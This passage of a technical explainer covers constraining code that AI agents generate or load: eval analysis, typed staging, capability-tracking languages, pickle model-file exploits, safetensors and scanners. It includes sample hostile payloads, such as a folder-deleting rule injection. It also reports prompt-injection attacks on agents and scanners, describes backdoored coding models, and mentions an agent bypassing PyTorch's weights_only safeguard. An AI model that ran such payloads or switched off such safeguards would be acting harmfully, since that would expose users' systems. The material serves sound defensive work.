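level = "verbose" if debug else "quiet"
eval("set_" + level + "()")
```

The value of `debug` is unknown, so the analyser follows both branches and records that `level` is one of two strings. Joining each to the fixed parts gives `set_verbose()` and `set_quiet()`. The analyser can then treat the line as an ordinary choice between two function calls. If neither function can delete a file, the `eval` can't either.

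A loop makes the list of possible texts endless:

```
code = "total"
for i in range(n):
    code = code + " + tax"
eval(code)
```

Here the analyser uses a step called widening, which replaces the growing list with a pattern that covers all of it, `total` followed by any number of copies of `+ tax`. If both variables are numbers, every string that fits the pattern only adds numbers. The methods in *SEA* and *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction* turn a description of the possible strings into an approximate program, which an analyser can examine like any other. The approximate program may contain endless loops that the real code lacks, which is a problem for someone who wants to replace the `eval` with it but not for someone looking for forbidden effects.

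The method fails when the text comes from outside:

```
with open("rule.txt") as f:
    rule = f.read().strip()
eval("total " + rule)
```

The possible texts are now `total` followed by anything. The rule `> 100` produces a comparison, but in a program that has imported `shutil`, the rule `and shutil.rmtree("archive")` deletes a folder whenever the total isn't zero. Knowing the first word of the text excludes almost nothing, so the analyser must again assume the worst.

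The programmer can rescue the analysis by checking the text first:

```
if re.fullmatch("[<>] [0-9]+", rule):
    eval("total " + rule)
```

The condition holds only if the whole rule consists of a comparison sign, a space and some digits. An analyser that accounts for the condition can establish that the `eval` only compares two numbers. The programmer can fix the program that reads `task.json` in a similar way, by replacing the open-ended lookup with a table of permitted names and functions. The call graph then needs only one arrow for each entry.

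### How often programs use eval

Whether string analysis is useful in practice depends on how programmers use `eval`. In the classic 2011 study, *The Eval that Men Do*, Richards, Hammer and colleagues modified the browser engine behind Safari to record every `eval` call and the origin of its text. They browsed the 100 most popular websites by hand for one to five minutes each, and loaded the 10,000 most popular automatically for 30 seconds, once without any interaction and once with random clicks.

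The researchers recorded 550,358 calls to `eval`. Of the 100 top sites, 82% used it, as did half of the 10,000 sites. Most of the strings passed to `eval` were simple. On the sites that the researchers used by hand, 76% of the strings fell into patterns that ordinary JavaScript could mostly replace, such as building a variable's name from two parts. Among the strings that fitted any of eight simple patterns, between 66% and 82% (depending on the data set) came from constants in the program, sometimes joined to simple values such as numbers. String analysis suits such cases well.

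The researchers had hoped to show that programmers could do without `eval`, but concluded that some uses, such as code generation, still needed it. They also found that `eval` accounted for less than half of the code that pages created as they ran. JavaScript has several other ways to turn text into code, including the `Function` constructor and timers that accept text, and researchers tended to overlook them.

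A year later, Jensen, Jonsson and Møller (2012), in *Remedying the Eval that Men Do*, automated the replacement within a dataflow analyser, which tracks the values that can reach each variable. Where the analyser can work out enough about the text passed to `eval`, the tool rewrites the call as ordinary code, which the analyser can then examine. On a small collection of patterns from popular sites, it removed many nontrivial uses of `eval` but not others. *Eval begone!*, by the Richards group, describes a tool that helps programmers make such replacements themselves. The group used it to remove `eval` from a real website.

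Both studies are dated because they describe websites from when JavaScript had only just gained a built-in function for reading JSON, a common text format, and sites often used `eval` for that job. Later measurements differ by language. *Complex Python Features in the Wild*, from 2022, found that Python programmers seldom use the dynamic features that can undermine static analysis. In R, a language for statistics, Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021), in *What We Eval in the Shadows*, recorded 49 million `eval` calls from the scripts of 15,401 packages, and judged its use more pervasive than earlier studies had reported for JavaScript. An agent that analyzes data may therefore encounter far more `eval` than one that writes web servers in Python.

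### Forbidding evaluation

A harness or platform can avoid the prediction problem by refusing to run generated text. Browsers offer this through the Content Security Policy, a list of rules that a website sends with its pages. If a policy restricts scripts, the browser refuses `eval` unless the policy contains the keyword `unsafe-eval`.

Many sites add the keyword. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found a policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that answered its crawl on 13 June 2026. Of those policies, 41.9% contained `unsafe-eval`, so at most 12% of all the sites blocked `eval`. The true share is lower, because some policies set no rule for scripts. Report URI sells a service for monitoring these policies, so it has an interest in showing that they are weak, but it publishes the raw data. The figures don't measure how many sites call `eval`.

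Trusted Types is a finer rule for web pages, which can turn text into running code by many routes, such as inserting HTML that contains a script. When a site turns it on, the browser rejects plain text at these points and accepts only typed values that ordinary code can't forge (*WebSpec*, 2022). Only functions that the site has registered, called policies, can create these values, so a reviewer can concentrate on a few policies instead of tracing every string in the program. But a policy that passes its input through unchanged gives no protection. Only 318 of the sites in Report URI's crawl required Trusted Types.

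A ban is harder to maintain outside the browser. Python's `dataclasses` module, which many programs use to define simple records, builds functions as text and runs them with `exec`, so a harness that blocked `exec` would break much ordinary software. A ban on `eval` and `exec` also wouldn't stop `make_checks.py`, which writes a file and starts a new process. To stop that, the harness would have to block programs from running any file written since the review, which would also prevent an agent from testing its own work.

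### Checking each piece when it appears

The harness can instead wait to check generated code until it exists. *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (Chugh, Meister and colleagues, 2009) presents this approach for web pages that load advertisements and libraries from other companies. The analyser first examines the code it has and, where code is missing, computes a residual check, a condition that the missing code must meet for the whole page to be safe. When the code arrives, the system applies the check, then repeats the process for any parts still unknown.

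Suppose that advertisements must not obtain the user's password, and the page's own code copies the password into a variable called `p`. The analyser tracks the copy and produces a check that the advertisement's code does not read `p`. The check is quick because it examines only the text of the new code. Chugh and colleagues report that such checks ran orders of magnitude faster than analysing the entire code.

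Running the analyser on `make_checks.py` would show that the script only reads `rules.csv`, writes `check.py` and starts it. The residual check could require that every line of `check.py` after the import compares one column with one number. The harness would run this check when the script tries to start `check.py`, and the check would fail if a row in `rules.csv` had added an unexpected function call.

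To do this, the harness has to intervene wherever text becomes code. A hook that checks only the agent's own commands, such as the one Monperrus wrote for piped downloads, runs too early. Python's interpreter can call functions known as audit hooks before it compiles text, imports a module or starts a process. A hook can stop the action by raising an error. According to Python's documentation, however, malicious code can bypass hooks installed from within Python. Each new process also starts without these hooks, so the harness has to rely on the operating system to cover every descendant process.

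The harness must also make sure the code it checked is the code that runs. If it reads `check.py` and another process then changes the file, the check no longer applies. The harness can prevent this by copying the file to a place where the program can't write, then checking and running the copy.

A program can generate code faster than a person can check it. One site in the 2011 study called `eval` 111,535 times in a session of random clicks. Asking a language model about each call would be slow and expensive, so most checks have to be simple rules about the code's text. Because of Rice's theorem, these rules will reject some harmless code. A rejection can also come late, after the generating program has deleted the old version of something that the generated code was going to replace. A harness could reduce the number of checks by approving the generator once, if the generator's language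 guaranteed that everything it produced was safe.

Checks on program text don't work on native code, the machine instructions that a processor runs directly. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) notes that even JavaScript's standard library is largely opaque to analysers, so someone has to model each built-in function by hand. That is feasible for a widely used library, but not for a binary that a program has just downloaded.

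Native code also bypasses the hooks. Once a Python program loads a compiled library, the library can open files and connections by calling the operating system directly, bypassing the interpreter. It can also write new machine instructions into memory and jump to them, so no new file or process appears for the harness to check. The operating system can stop a process from executing memory it has written, but Node.js normally needs to do this because it compiles JavaScript into machine code as it runs. A harness can reject libraries whose hashes nobody has approved, and confine the process in case an approved library is harmful.

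## Can a programming language guarantee anything about the code it generates?

Approving a code generator once is enough only if its language limits the programs it can produce. Most generators have no such limit because they build programs as text. Scala LMS's *Generative Programming Basics*, a tutorial for a code-generating library, starts with a function that writes out a repeated multiplication. In Python it looks like this:

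```
def power(x, n):
    if n == 0:
        return "1"
    return "(" + x + " * " + power(x, n - 1) + ")"
```

`power("x", 3)` returns the text `(x * (x * (x * 1)))`. But `power("x + 1", 2)` returns `(x + 1 * (x + 1 * 1))`, which equals 2x + 1 instead of (x + 1)², because multiplication comes before addition. A caller could also pass an unmatched bracket, or a command that deletes a folder, and the function would copy it into the result.

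Other generators build a syntax tree, a data structure that mirrors the program's grammar. This prevents unmatched brackets, but the tree can still describe a program that multiplies a number by a person's name, as the University of Wrocław course slides *Multi Stage Programming* point out. Multi-stage programming also gives every piece of generated code a type, which the compiler checks.

### A power function without a loop

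MetaOCaml, an extension of the OCaml language, has three constructs for this:

- Brackets, or quotes, turn an expression into code without computing it. `.<1 + 2>.` is code for a sum, and its type is `int code`, meaning code that yields an integer.
- An escape, or splice, marks a hole in quoted code. The expression after `.~` runs immediately and must return code, which fills the hole.
- `Runcode.run` compiles finished code and runs it.

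An ordinary power function checks at every step whether it has multiplied often enough. A program that needs millions of fifth powers can avoid those checks by generating a special version:

```
let rec power n x =
  if n = 0 then .<1>.
  else .<.~x * .~(power (n - 1) x)>.

let power5 = .<fun x -> .~(power 5 .<x>.)>.
```

Here `n` is an ordinary number, which the generator knows, and `x` is code for a number that somebody will supply later. As Taha (2004) explains in *A Gentle Introduction to Multi-stage Programming*, an escape cancels the brackets around the code it inserts. The last line therefore expands like this:

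```
.<fun x -> .~(power 5 .<x>.)>.
.<fun x -> x * .~(power 4 .<x>.)>.
.<fun x -> x * (x * .~(power 3 .<x>.))>.
.<fun x -> x * (x * (x * .~(power 2 .<x>.)))>.
.<fun x -> x * (x * (x * (x * .~(power 1 .<x>.))))>.
.<fun x -> x * (x * (x * (x * (x * .~(power 0 .<x>.)))))>.
.<fun x -> x * (x * (x * (x * (x * 1))))>.
```

The result contains no loop, no test and no call to `power`. `Runcode.run power5` turns it into a function that returns 32 for 2 and 243 for 3.

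The earlier mistake can't happen here, because `power 2 .<x + 1>.` inserts the sum as a unit. MetaOCaml also renames the variables in generated functions, for example to `x_1`, so that two functions that both use `x` don't interfere. *MetaOCaml Theory and Implementation* (Kiselyov, 2023) shows the output.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The compiler checks quoted code when it checks the generator. If the programmer replaced `.<1>.` with `.<"one">.`, the compiler would reject `power` before it could generate any code, because multiplication needs integers. A well-typed generator therefore produces only well-typed code, whatever its input, so the versions for n = 5 and n = 6 don't need separate type checks.

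Taha and Sheard (1997) introduced the language MetaML in *Multi Stage Programming with Explicit Annotations* to give generators this kind of support. They observed that programs already ran in stages. The tool Yacc, for example, reads a grammar and writes a C program, which somebody compiles and then runs. But almost every such system had its own improvised way of handling the stages.

The compiler needs few extra rules. If an expression has type `int`, the same expression in brackets has type `int code`. If an expression has type `int code`, an escape in front of it produces an `int` in the surrounding quoted code. The compiler also records the stage at which each variable is introduced and rejects code that uses the variable at an earlier stage. For example, it would reject `.<fun x -> .~(power x .<x>.)>.` because the generator would have to multiply x times before x has a value.

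Davies and Pfenning (1996), in *A Modal Analysis of Staged Computation*, found a basis for such rules in modal logic, which studies what must be true as well as what is true. In the system S4, □A means that A holds in every world reachable from this one. If the worlds are stages of computation, □A is the type of code that yields an A, since the code has to make sense at whatever later stage it runs. In S4, □A implies A, which corresponds to running the code to get its value. A does not in general imply □A, just as a program can hold a value without having source code for it. Davies and Pfenning also showed that, for an earlier two-stage language, their rules accept exactly the programs that respect the order of the stages.

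The box in S4 describes complete code. MetaML and MetaOCaml also allow fragments such as `.<x>.`, whose variable has meaning only inside the function the generator is building. The power example depends on such fragments, but they weaken the guarantee.

### Scope extrusion

A generator with side effects can carry a fragment out of the function that gives its variable a meaning. This is scope extrusion. Murase and Igarashi (2026), in *Refined^2 Environment Classifiers*, give a minimal example, shown here in MetaOCaml's notation:

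```
let r = ref .<1>.
let f = .<fun x -> .~(r := .<x>.; .<x>.)>.
let lost = !r
```

The first line creates `r`, a storage cell that holds code. While building a function, the second line saves the fragment `.<x>.` in the cell. The third line reads the fragment back, so `lost` contains the variable `x` without its definition. Its type is still `int code`, so the compiler accepts it.

Programmers can introduce scope errors when they optimise generated code. *Handling Scope Checks (Extended Version)* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that multiplies matrices with three nested loops, over i, k and j. To avoid repeated work, the generator moves some expressions out of the inner loops. If a programmer later swaps the k and j loops but forgets to change where those expressions go, the generated program reads an element in row k outside the loop that defines k.

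The original MetaOCaml looked for such errors after the generator had finished, and its error messages referred to the generated code, which the programmer hadn't written. Its successor, BER MetaOCaml, checks whenever the generator assembles a new piece of code, so it can report the mistake close to its cause. But it rejects some safe generators, in which a fragment leaves its scope and later returns, and it misses a few unusual errors. Lee and colleagues designed a third check that accepts safe generators of this kind, proved it correct, and added it to MacoCaml, another extension of OCaml.

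None of the three checks can find a mistake until somebody runs the generator. Murase and Igarashi instead put the scope into the type. In their system, the cell `r` may hold only code that is valid at the program's top level, and `.<x>.` has a type tied to the function's interior. The compiler therefore rejects the assignment, and the generator never starts. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step, has checked their proofs. Such type systems are still uncommon in practice, partly because programmers tend to prefer simpler ones even when they are less safe, according to Lee and colleagues.

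### Template Haskell, Scala 3 and MetaOCaml

According to a timeline by Xie (2022), Sheard and Peyton Jones added Template Haskell to the Haskell language in 2002, and MetaOCaml followed in 2003. In the original, untyped Template Haskell, all generated expressions have the same type, whether they produce a number or text.

| System | Type of code that yields an integer | When the compiler first checks the generated code | When the generated code runs |
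|---|---|---|---|
| Untyped Template Haskell | `Q Exp` | After inserting it into a program | With the finished program |
| Typed Template Haskell | `Code Q Int` | With the generator | With the finished program |
| Scala 3 macros | `Expr[Int]` | With the generator | With the finished program |
| MetaOCaml | `int code` | With the generator | During the generator's run, or later from a file |

Untyped Template Haskell also prevents ill-typed programs from running, because the compiler checks generated code after inserting it. But this check happens at each use, so a mistake in a published generator may first appear in somebody else's project. Scala's macros also have a reflection interface for building syntax trees by hand, but using it loses the guarantee. The typed systems all rely on checks during generation to find scope extrusion.

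In Haskell and Scala, the generator runs inside the compiler with the user's permissions, as Rust's procedural macros do. Haskell's type `Code Q Int` describes what the generator returns, but a generator of that type can still read a private key while it runs.

### Well-typed code can delete files

This MetaOCaml expression also has type `int code`:

```
.<Sys.remove "notes.txt"; 5>.
```

Running it deletes the file and returns 5. OCaml's type `int` describes only the value an expression yields, not anything else the expression does. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a program's shape, which ordinary types govern, from its authority. MetaML-style types don't cover authority, which is what matters for a harness.

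A language can guarantee some things about generated code if its types record effects. In Haskell, an expression of type `Int` can't touch a file or the network, because every function that does so has a type marked `IO`, and the mark spreads to whatever uses the function. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a public calculator in which a model writes a program for each request and the harness requires the program to have type `Int`. If a user asks for a factorial and the deletion of every file on the server, the model may write a program that does both, but the compiler rejects it.

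The harness also has to block Haskell functions that make an effect look like a plain value. A restricted mode called Safe Haskell forbids them. It also forbids Template Haskell, whose macros would let the model's code run during compilation.

### A generator with only permitted operations

The other way is to leave the forbidden operations out of the generator's vocabulary. The script `make_checks.py` from the previous section copied rows of a table into a Python file, so a row could contain any Python code. This MetaOCaml version accepts only three kinds of rule:

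```
type rule =
  | Above of string * int
  | Below of string * int
  | Both of rule * rule

let rec generate read rule =
  match rule with
  | Above (column, n) -> .<.~(read column) > n>.
  | Below (column, n) -> .<.~(read column) < n>.
  | Both (a, b) ->
      .<.~(generate read a) && .~(generate read b)>.
```

The harness supplies `read`, which returns code that looks up one column. The rule `Both (Above ("total", 0), Below ("tax", 100))` then becomes a program that tests whether the total is above 0 and the tax is below 100.

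A short argument covers every program that `generate` can produce. The first two cases compare a column with a fixed number, and the third joins two smaller programs of the same kind. If E(p) stands for the effects of an operation p, then

E(generated program) ⊆ E(read) ∪ E(>) ∪ E(<) ∪ E(&&)

The last three operations have no side effects when applied to integers and truth values, so the generated program can only read columns. An attacker who controls the whole table can choose only the columns and the numbers, because no value of type `rule` represents deleting a file. A reviewer needs to read `generate` and `read` only once. However, anyone who wants to compare two columns has to add a fourth kind of rule first.

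Zhou and colleagues built a larger version of this for an agent that compiles bibliographies. The model may write any Haskell program of a type called `BibIO`, which allows three operations with effects: searching the DBLP database of computer science papers, fetching an entry from it, and appending an entry to a file. The program can sort and filter freely, but the append operation accepts only entries of a special type that only the fetch operation can create, so the model can't add a paper it made up.

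In ETAS, a language for agent systems (Tan, Wang and colleagues, *ETAS*, 2026), a rule can require that a request for approval come before any request to change a repository. If the compiler can't prove that a program obeys the rule, it adds a monitor that blocks violations while the program runs. The rule covers only the order, so the program must still check whether the person said yes.

### Models that write typed code

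Agents mostly write shell commands and Python, and neither offers any of these guarantees. A shell script is text that the shell interprets as it goes. Python generates code as strings, doesn't enforce type annotations at run time and doesn't record effects. Models write both languages well because their training data contains so much of both, so a safer language has to overcome that advantage.

Since 2025 several groups have tried to provide such guarantees. In *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes in a small subset of Python, and a translator turns the code into a language that separates external calls from internal logic. The harness can then collect several external calls and ask the user to approve them together. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for agents, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary Python.

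*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a restricted mode of Scala 3 that forbids unchecked type casts and reflection. The compiler tracks capabilities, which are values that a program must hold before it can use a resource such as a folder or a server. Secret files arrive in a wrapper that accepts only functions holding no capabilities, so the agent's code can count the words in a secret document but can't send them anywhere. In 131 trials per model, neither of two models leaked a secret from the wrapper. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

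A language model can write anything, so it is not a well-typed generator in MetaML's sense, and these systems have to check each whole program before any of it runs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns text where the caller expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the same mistake would appear only after the subtraction.

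The checks also cover programs that ask a model for more code, which their system and Zhou's both allow. The compiler infers the new code's required type from where the program will use it. A program of type `BibIO` can therefore request another `BibIO` program or one with no effects, but not one with unrestricted file access.

L3M, a harness written in the proof language Lean, lets agents add tools to themselves, and each tool's type includes a "permission request" that lists the permissions it asks for (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026, *L3M*). Lean can run code while it processes a source file, so checking a new tool could itself run malicious code. L3M therefore inspects the syntax first, but its proof that a new tool gains no extra authority still assumes that this processing step can be trusted.

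*MAGS* (2026) describes a system that translates finished programs into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, instead of asking the model to write in a safe language. The system proves that the programs obey a set of rules, then compiles them back. Language models write most of those rules from documentation, starting from a small core written by people. Before the system uses a set of rules, the set must accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones, which are few tests for rules that every later proof depends on.

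### What the restriction costs

Enforced policies can block a lot of useful work. Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case for their system, in which part of the agent obeys any instruction hidden in the data it reads. Without policies, up to 42% of 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 312 tasks under attack, down from 557.

A restricted language can lower an agent's performance when there are no attacks, depending on what it replaces. Odersky and colleagues found that models writing Scala did slightly better on customer-service tasks than the same models calling tools one at a time. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared an unrestricted shell with programs that could act only through a fixed catalogue of typed tools, using office and professional tasks. Across two benchmarks and two models,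 the agents with the shell scored 7 to 22 percentage points higher. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell wherever the operator can isolate it, and the catalogue where security rules require one.

In tests on repairing real software, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of the problems with the Scala system, nearly matching its 43.3% with ordinary tools. But the agent could still run shell commands in those tests, through Scala functions that allow only listed programs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover what an external program does, so the protection then depends on which programs are listed. They give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples of safe programs. `sbt`, Scala's usual build tool, runs the project's build definition, which is itself a Scala program without the restrictions. An agent that can edit that file and start `sbt` can therefore run any code, unless a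 sandbox also confines the build.

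## When does loading an AI model run code?

Loading an AI model can run somebody else's code, just as starting a build tool can. The file that holds the model's numbers may also contain instructions, or the model may come with Python files that the loading library imports.

### Instructions inside the file

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle is a small program that rebuilds an object. Python runs it on a simple interpreter called the pickle virtual machine. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items only at the top.

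Rebuilding some objects requires a function call, so a class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments. This harmless class uses the method to print a greeting:

```
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

When somebody saves a `Greeting` object, pickle writes the function's name and the argument to the file. Apart from some bookkeeping, the file then contains six instructions:

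| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO 3` | Notes the version of the format | Empty |
| `GLOBAL 'builtins print'` | Imports the module `builtins` and fetches `print` from it | `print` |
| `BINUNICODE 'hello'` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE1` | Turns the text into a list of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both items, calls `print('hello')` and adds the result | `None` |
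| `STOP` | Returns the top item to the program | Empty |

The greeting appears on the screen at `REDUCE`, before the program that opened the file has received anything. If the program checks afterwards that it got a proper model, the code has already run.

According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a pickle stores functions by name, without their code. A malicious file can therefore call only functions that the machine can import, but these include `eval` and functions that delete folders or start a shell. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a malicious model that passed a string of code to `eval`. The model came from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Only two of the 258 steps they recorded for this file mattered for security.

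A standard PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The model's numbers are in a folder called `data`, and a pickle called `data.pkl` contains the instructions for rebuilding the model from them. Python's `pickletools` program lists a pickle's instructions without running them.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one. The stricter interpreter imports nothing during loading and calls only functions on a short list, mainly those that rebuild plain arrays of numbers. It would stop with an error at the greeting file's `GLOBAL` instruction because `print` is not on the list.

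The option dates from 2022, but at first users had to turn it on. In November 2024, PyTorch's developers announced in a post, *BC-Breaking Change*, that it would be on by default from version 2.6. They cited a recent case in which an intern at the technology company ByteDance had attacked training runs by hiding code in checkpoints, the files that save a model during training.

Ji'an Zhou found a hole in the restriction. `torch.load` also accepted an old format based on tar archives, which it could load only in the unsafe way. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), it did so even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6 refuses such files when the option is on. The flaw also weakened vLLM, a program for serving language models, which had turned the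 option on in response to an earlier vulnerability. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357* reports that this did not solve the problem with older versions of PyTorch.

Zhou is also credited with finding a second flaw, in the stricter interpreter. It let an instruction meant for dictionaries act on other objects, which could corrupt memory and possibly run an attacker's code, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). Version 2.10 fixed the flaw, but PyTorch's developers acknowledge in the documentation that memory corruption may still be possible.

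The restriction also blocks many harmless models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. Some libraries therefore switch the restriction off. Flair, a text-processing library, does so inside its own loading function, so an agent that calls this function gets the unrestricted loader without asking for it.

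When PyTorch refuses to load a file, the first remedy in its error message is to set `weights_only=False`, with a warning to do this only for trusted sources. An agent trying to finish a task could easily follow the suggestion. A harness can prevent this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides the `weights_only` argument in every call to `torch.load`. The variable has no effect on programs that call Python's pickle module directly.

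Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader with a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions its genuine models need. PickleBall loaded 201 of 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for `weights_only`, and both stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still build an attack entirely from permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such case.

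### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has three parts: the length of the header, the header, and the raw numbers. A tiny file that holds three numbers could look like this:

```
first 8 bytes:  65
next 65 bytes:  {"bias": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
last 12 bytes:  the three numbers
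```

The header is JSON text describing an array called `bias`, which contains three 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the array runs from position 0 to 12 of the data. The loader reads the length, then the header, and checks that each array's shape and number type fit its byte range. Then it copies the bytes into memory.

None of these steps can run code from the file, because no field in the header names a function to call. An attacker who controls the whole file can choose only labels, shapes and numbers. They could still exploit a bug in the parser, but the parser does little, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format.

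A program can also read the header without downloading the model. The example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* requests the first eight bytes of a file from the web, then just the header.

A repository that offers safetensors files may still contain pickles, because publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings.

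### Python code beside the weights

A safetensors file holds a model's numbers but not the calculations that use them. For common designs, the installed library already contains the calculations. Publishers of new designs often put them in Python files in the model's repository. If the caller passes `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, downloads these files, which have names like `modeling_*.py`, and imports them, which runs their code with all the user's permissions.

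Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the library imports the Python files whatever format the weights are in. `weights_only` doesn't prevent it either, because it restricts only the pickle interpreter.

Few models need the option, but some well-known ones do. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. They also collected repositories from four other platforms, and about half of the 128,487 Python files in the whole collection could run while a model was loading.

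Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways an attacker could use this. The attacker could copy a popular model, add malicious code and publish the result as an improved version, or take over a trusted publisher's account and change the code in the original repository.

By default, Transformers fetches the latest version of a repository, but the caller can pin an exact commit with the `revision` option and keep getting the files from before the takeover. If the repository borrows code from another one, the caller must pin that too, with `code_revision`. Like a lockfile, the pin doesn't help if the model was malicious from the start or if its code downloads more code.

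PyTorch has a similar service, PyTorch Hub. According to the release notes *pypi torch 2.11.0*, its loading function used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only a warning, and now asks for confirmation. This helps human users, but an agent can skip the prompt by passing `trust_repo=True`.

### Templates and custom layers

Other formats hold mostly data but can include some code. GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, can contain a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. In 2024, researchers found that the library llama-cpp-python processed these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run Python code (CVE-2024-34359).

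Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets models include custom layers containing Python functions. Its safe mode blocks these layers, but a flaw disclosed in 2025 let an altered configuration file run code even in safe mode (CVE-2025-1550). Kellas and colleagues write that TensorFlow's SavedModel format and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, also permit operations that attackers could abuse, though they knew of no real attacks.

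### How common pickle files still are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9%. Qin and colleagues later found them in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%) popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first study included older repositories and relied on file extensions, while the second also tested files whose type was unclear. The lower figure suggests that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats, but one of the new pickle files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

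### How well scanners work

Scanners examine a model file before anyone loads it. Most classify a pickle by the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan mainly looks for forbidden names, Fickling permits only those on a short list, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both approaches.

Function names are a poor guide to whether a file is malicious, because harmless files can use the same functions as malicious ones. Many image-recognition models need `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name and is also useful to attackers. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

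Their own scanner, DITTO, imitates the pickle interpreter without carrying out any suspicious import or call. It records how the file would use each function, removes the routine steps, and asks a language model whether the rest looks like an attack. They tested it and three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
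|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner failed to process. This makes the older scanners look better than they are, because all of them failed to read seven malicious files packed in unusual ways. A harness should therefore treat a failed scan as a reason not to load the file.

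False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for every real one, and DITTO about 7. Users who see hundreds of false alarms will probably start ignoring the alarms.

DITTO's result depends on the language model behind it. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the model. Qin and colleagues tried one such message, which failed, but a single attempt is little evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers also designed DITTO after studying many of the files in the test, so it may do worse on new attacks.

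Scanners such as PickleScan and ModelScan look mainly inside model files, so a clean result from them isn't evidence that the Python code stored alongside the weights is safe. Siddiq and colleagues ran these two scanners and two others on the repositories they studied, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading.

### Safe to load, unsafe to obey

A file can be safe to load and still contain a harmful model. Suppose an attacker trains a coding model to add a hidden weakness to its code whenever a request mentions a certain company, then publishes the model in safetensors format without any Python files. Loading it runs none of the attacker's code, and a scanner would correctly pass it. The harm begins when an agent runs a program the model wrote.

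Qin and colleagues list related dangers from earlier research, including models trained on poisoned data and models that write and assemble malware as they run. DITTO doesn't look for these, and reading the file wouldn't reveal them, because the behaviour is spread across millions or billions of numbers. A few test requests could also miss the weakness if none mentioned the company. Even after loading a model safely, a harness therefore still has to check and confine the code the model writes, as it would any other untrusted code.

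## What do hermetic and reproducible builds prove?

Confining code is easiest during a build, because a build needs little more than source files and tools. A hermetic build can use only its declared inputs. A reproducible build gives identical output bytes whenever somebody repeats it from the same inputs. A build can have either property without the other.

Write the output of a build as

o = b(d, u, t)

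where *d* stands for the declared inputs, *u* for undeclared files and servers, and *t* for whatever changes from run to run, such as the clock or the order in which parallel tasks finish. A hermetic build has no access to *u*. A reproducible build gives the same *o* whenever *d* is the same.

A program that displays its own build date can have a hermetic build, with no network access or stray files, but its bytes will differ from day to day. Conversely, a build script might download a table from a website every time it runs. The build looks reproducible as long as the website serves the same table, but it isn't hermetic, and the website's owner can change the program at any time by changing the table. Repeating the build a few times can't rule this out, because each test covers only that day's *u* and *t*.

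### A Nix build step by step

Nix is a package manager that builds each package from a recipe. This is a recipe for an invented program called `tides`:

```
{ stdenv, fetchFromGitHub, ncurses }:

stdenv.mkDerivation {
  pname = "tides";
  version = "1.4";
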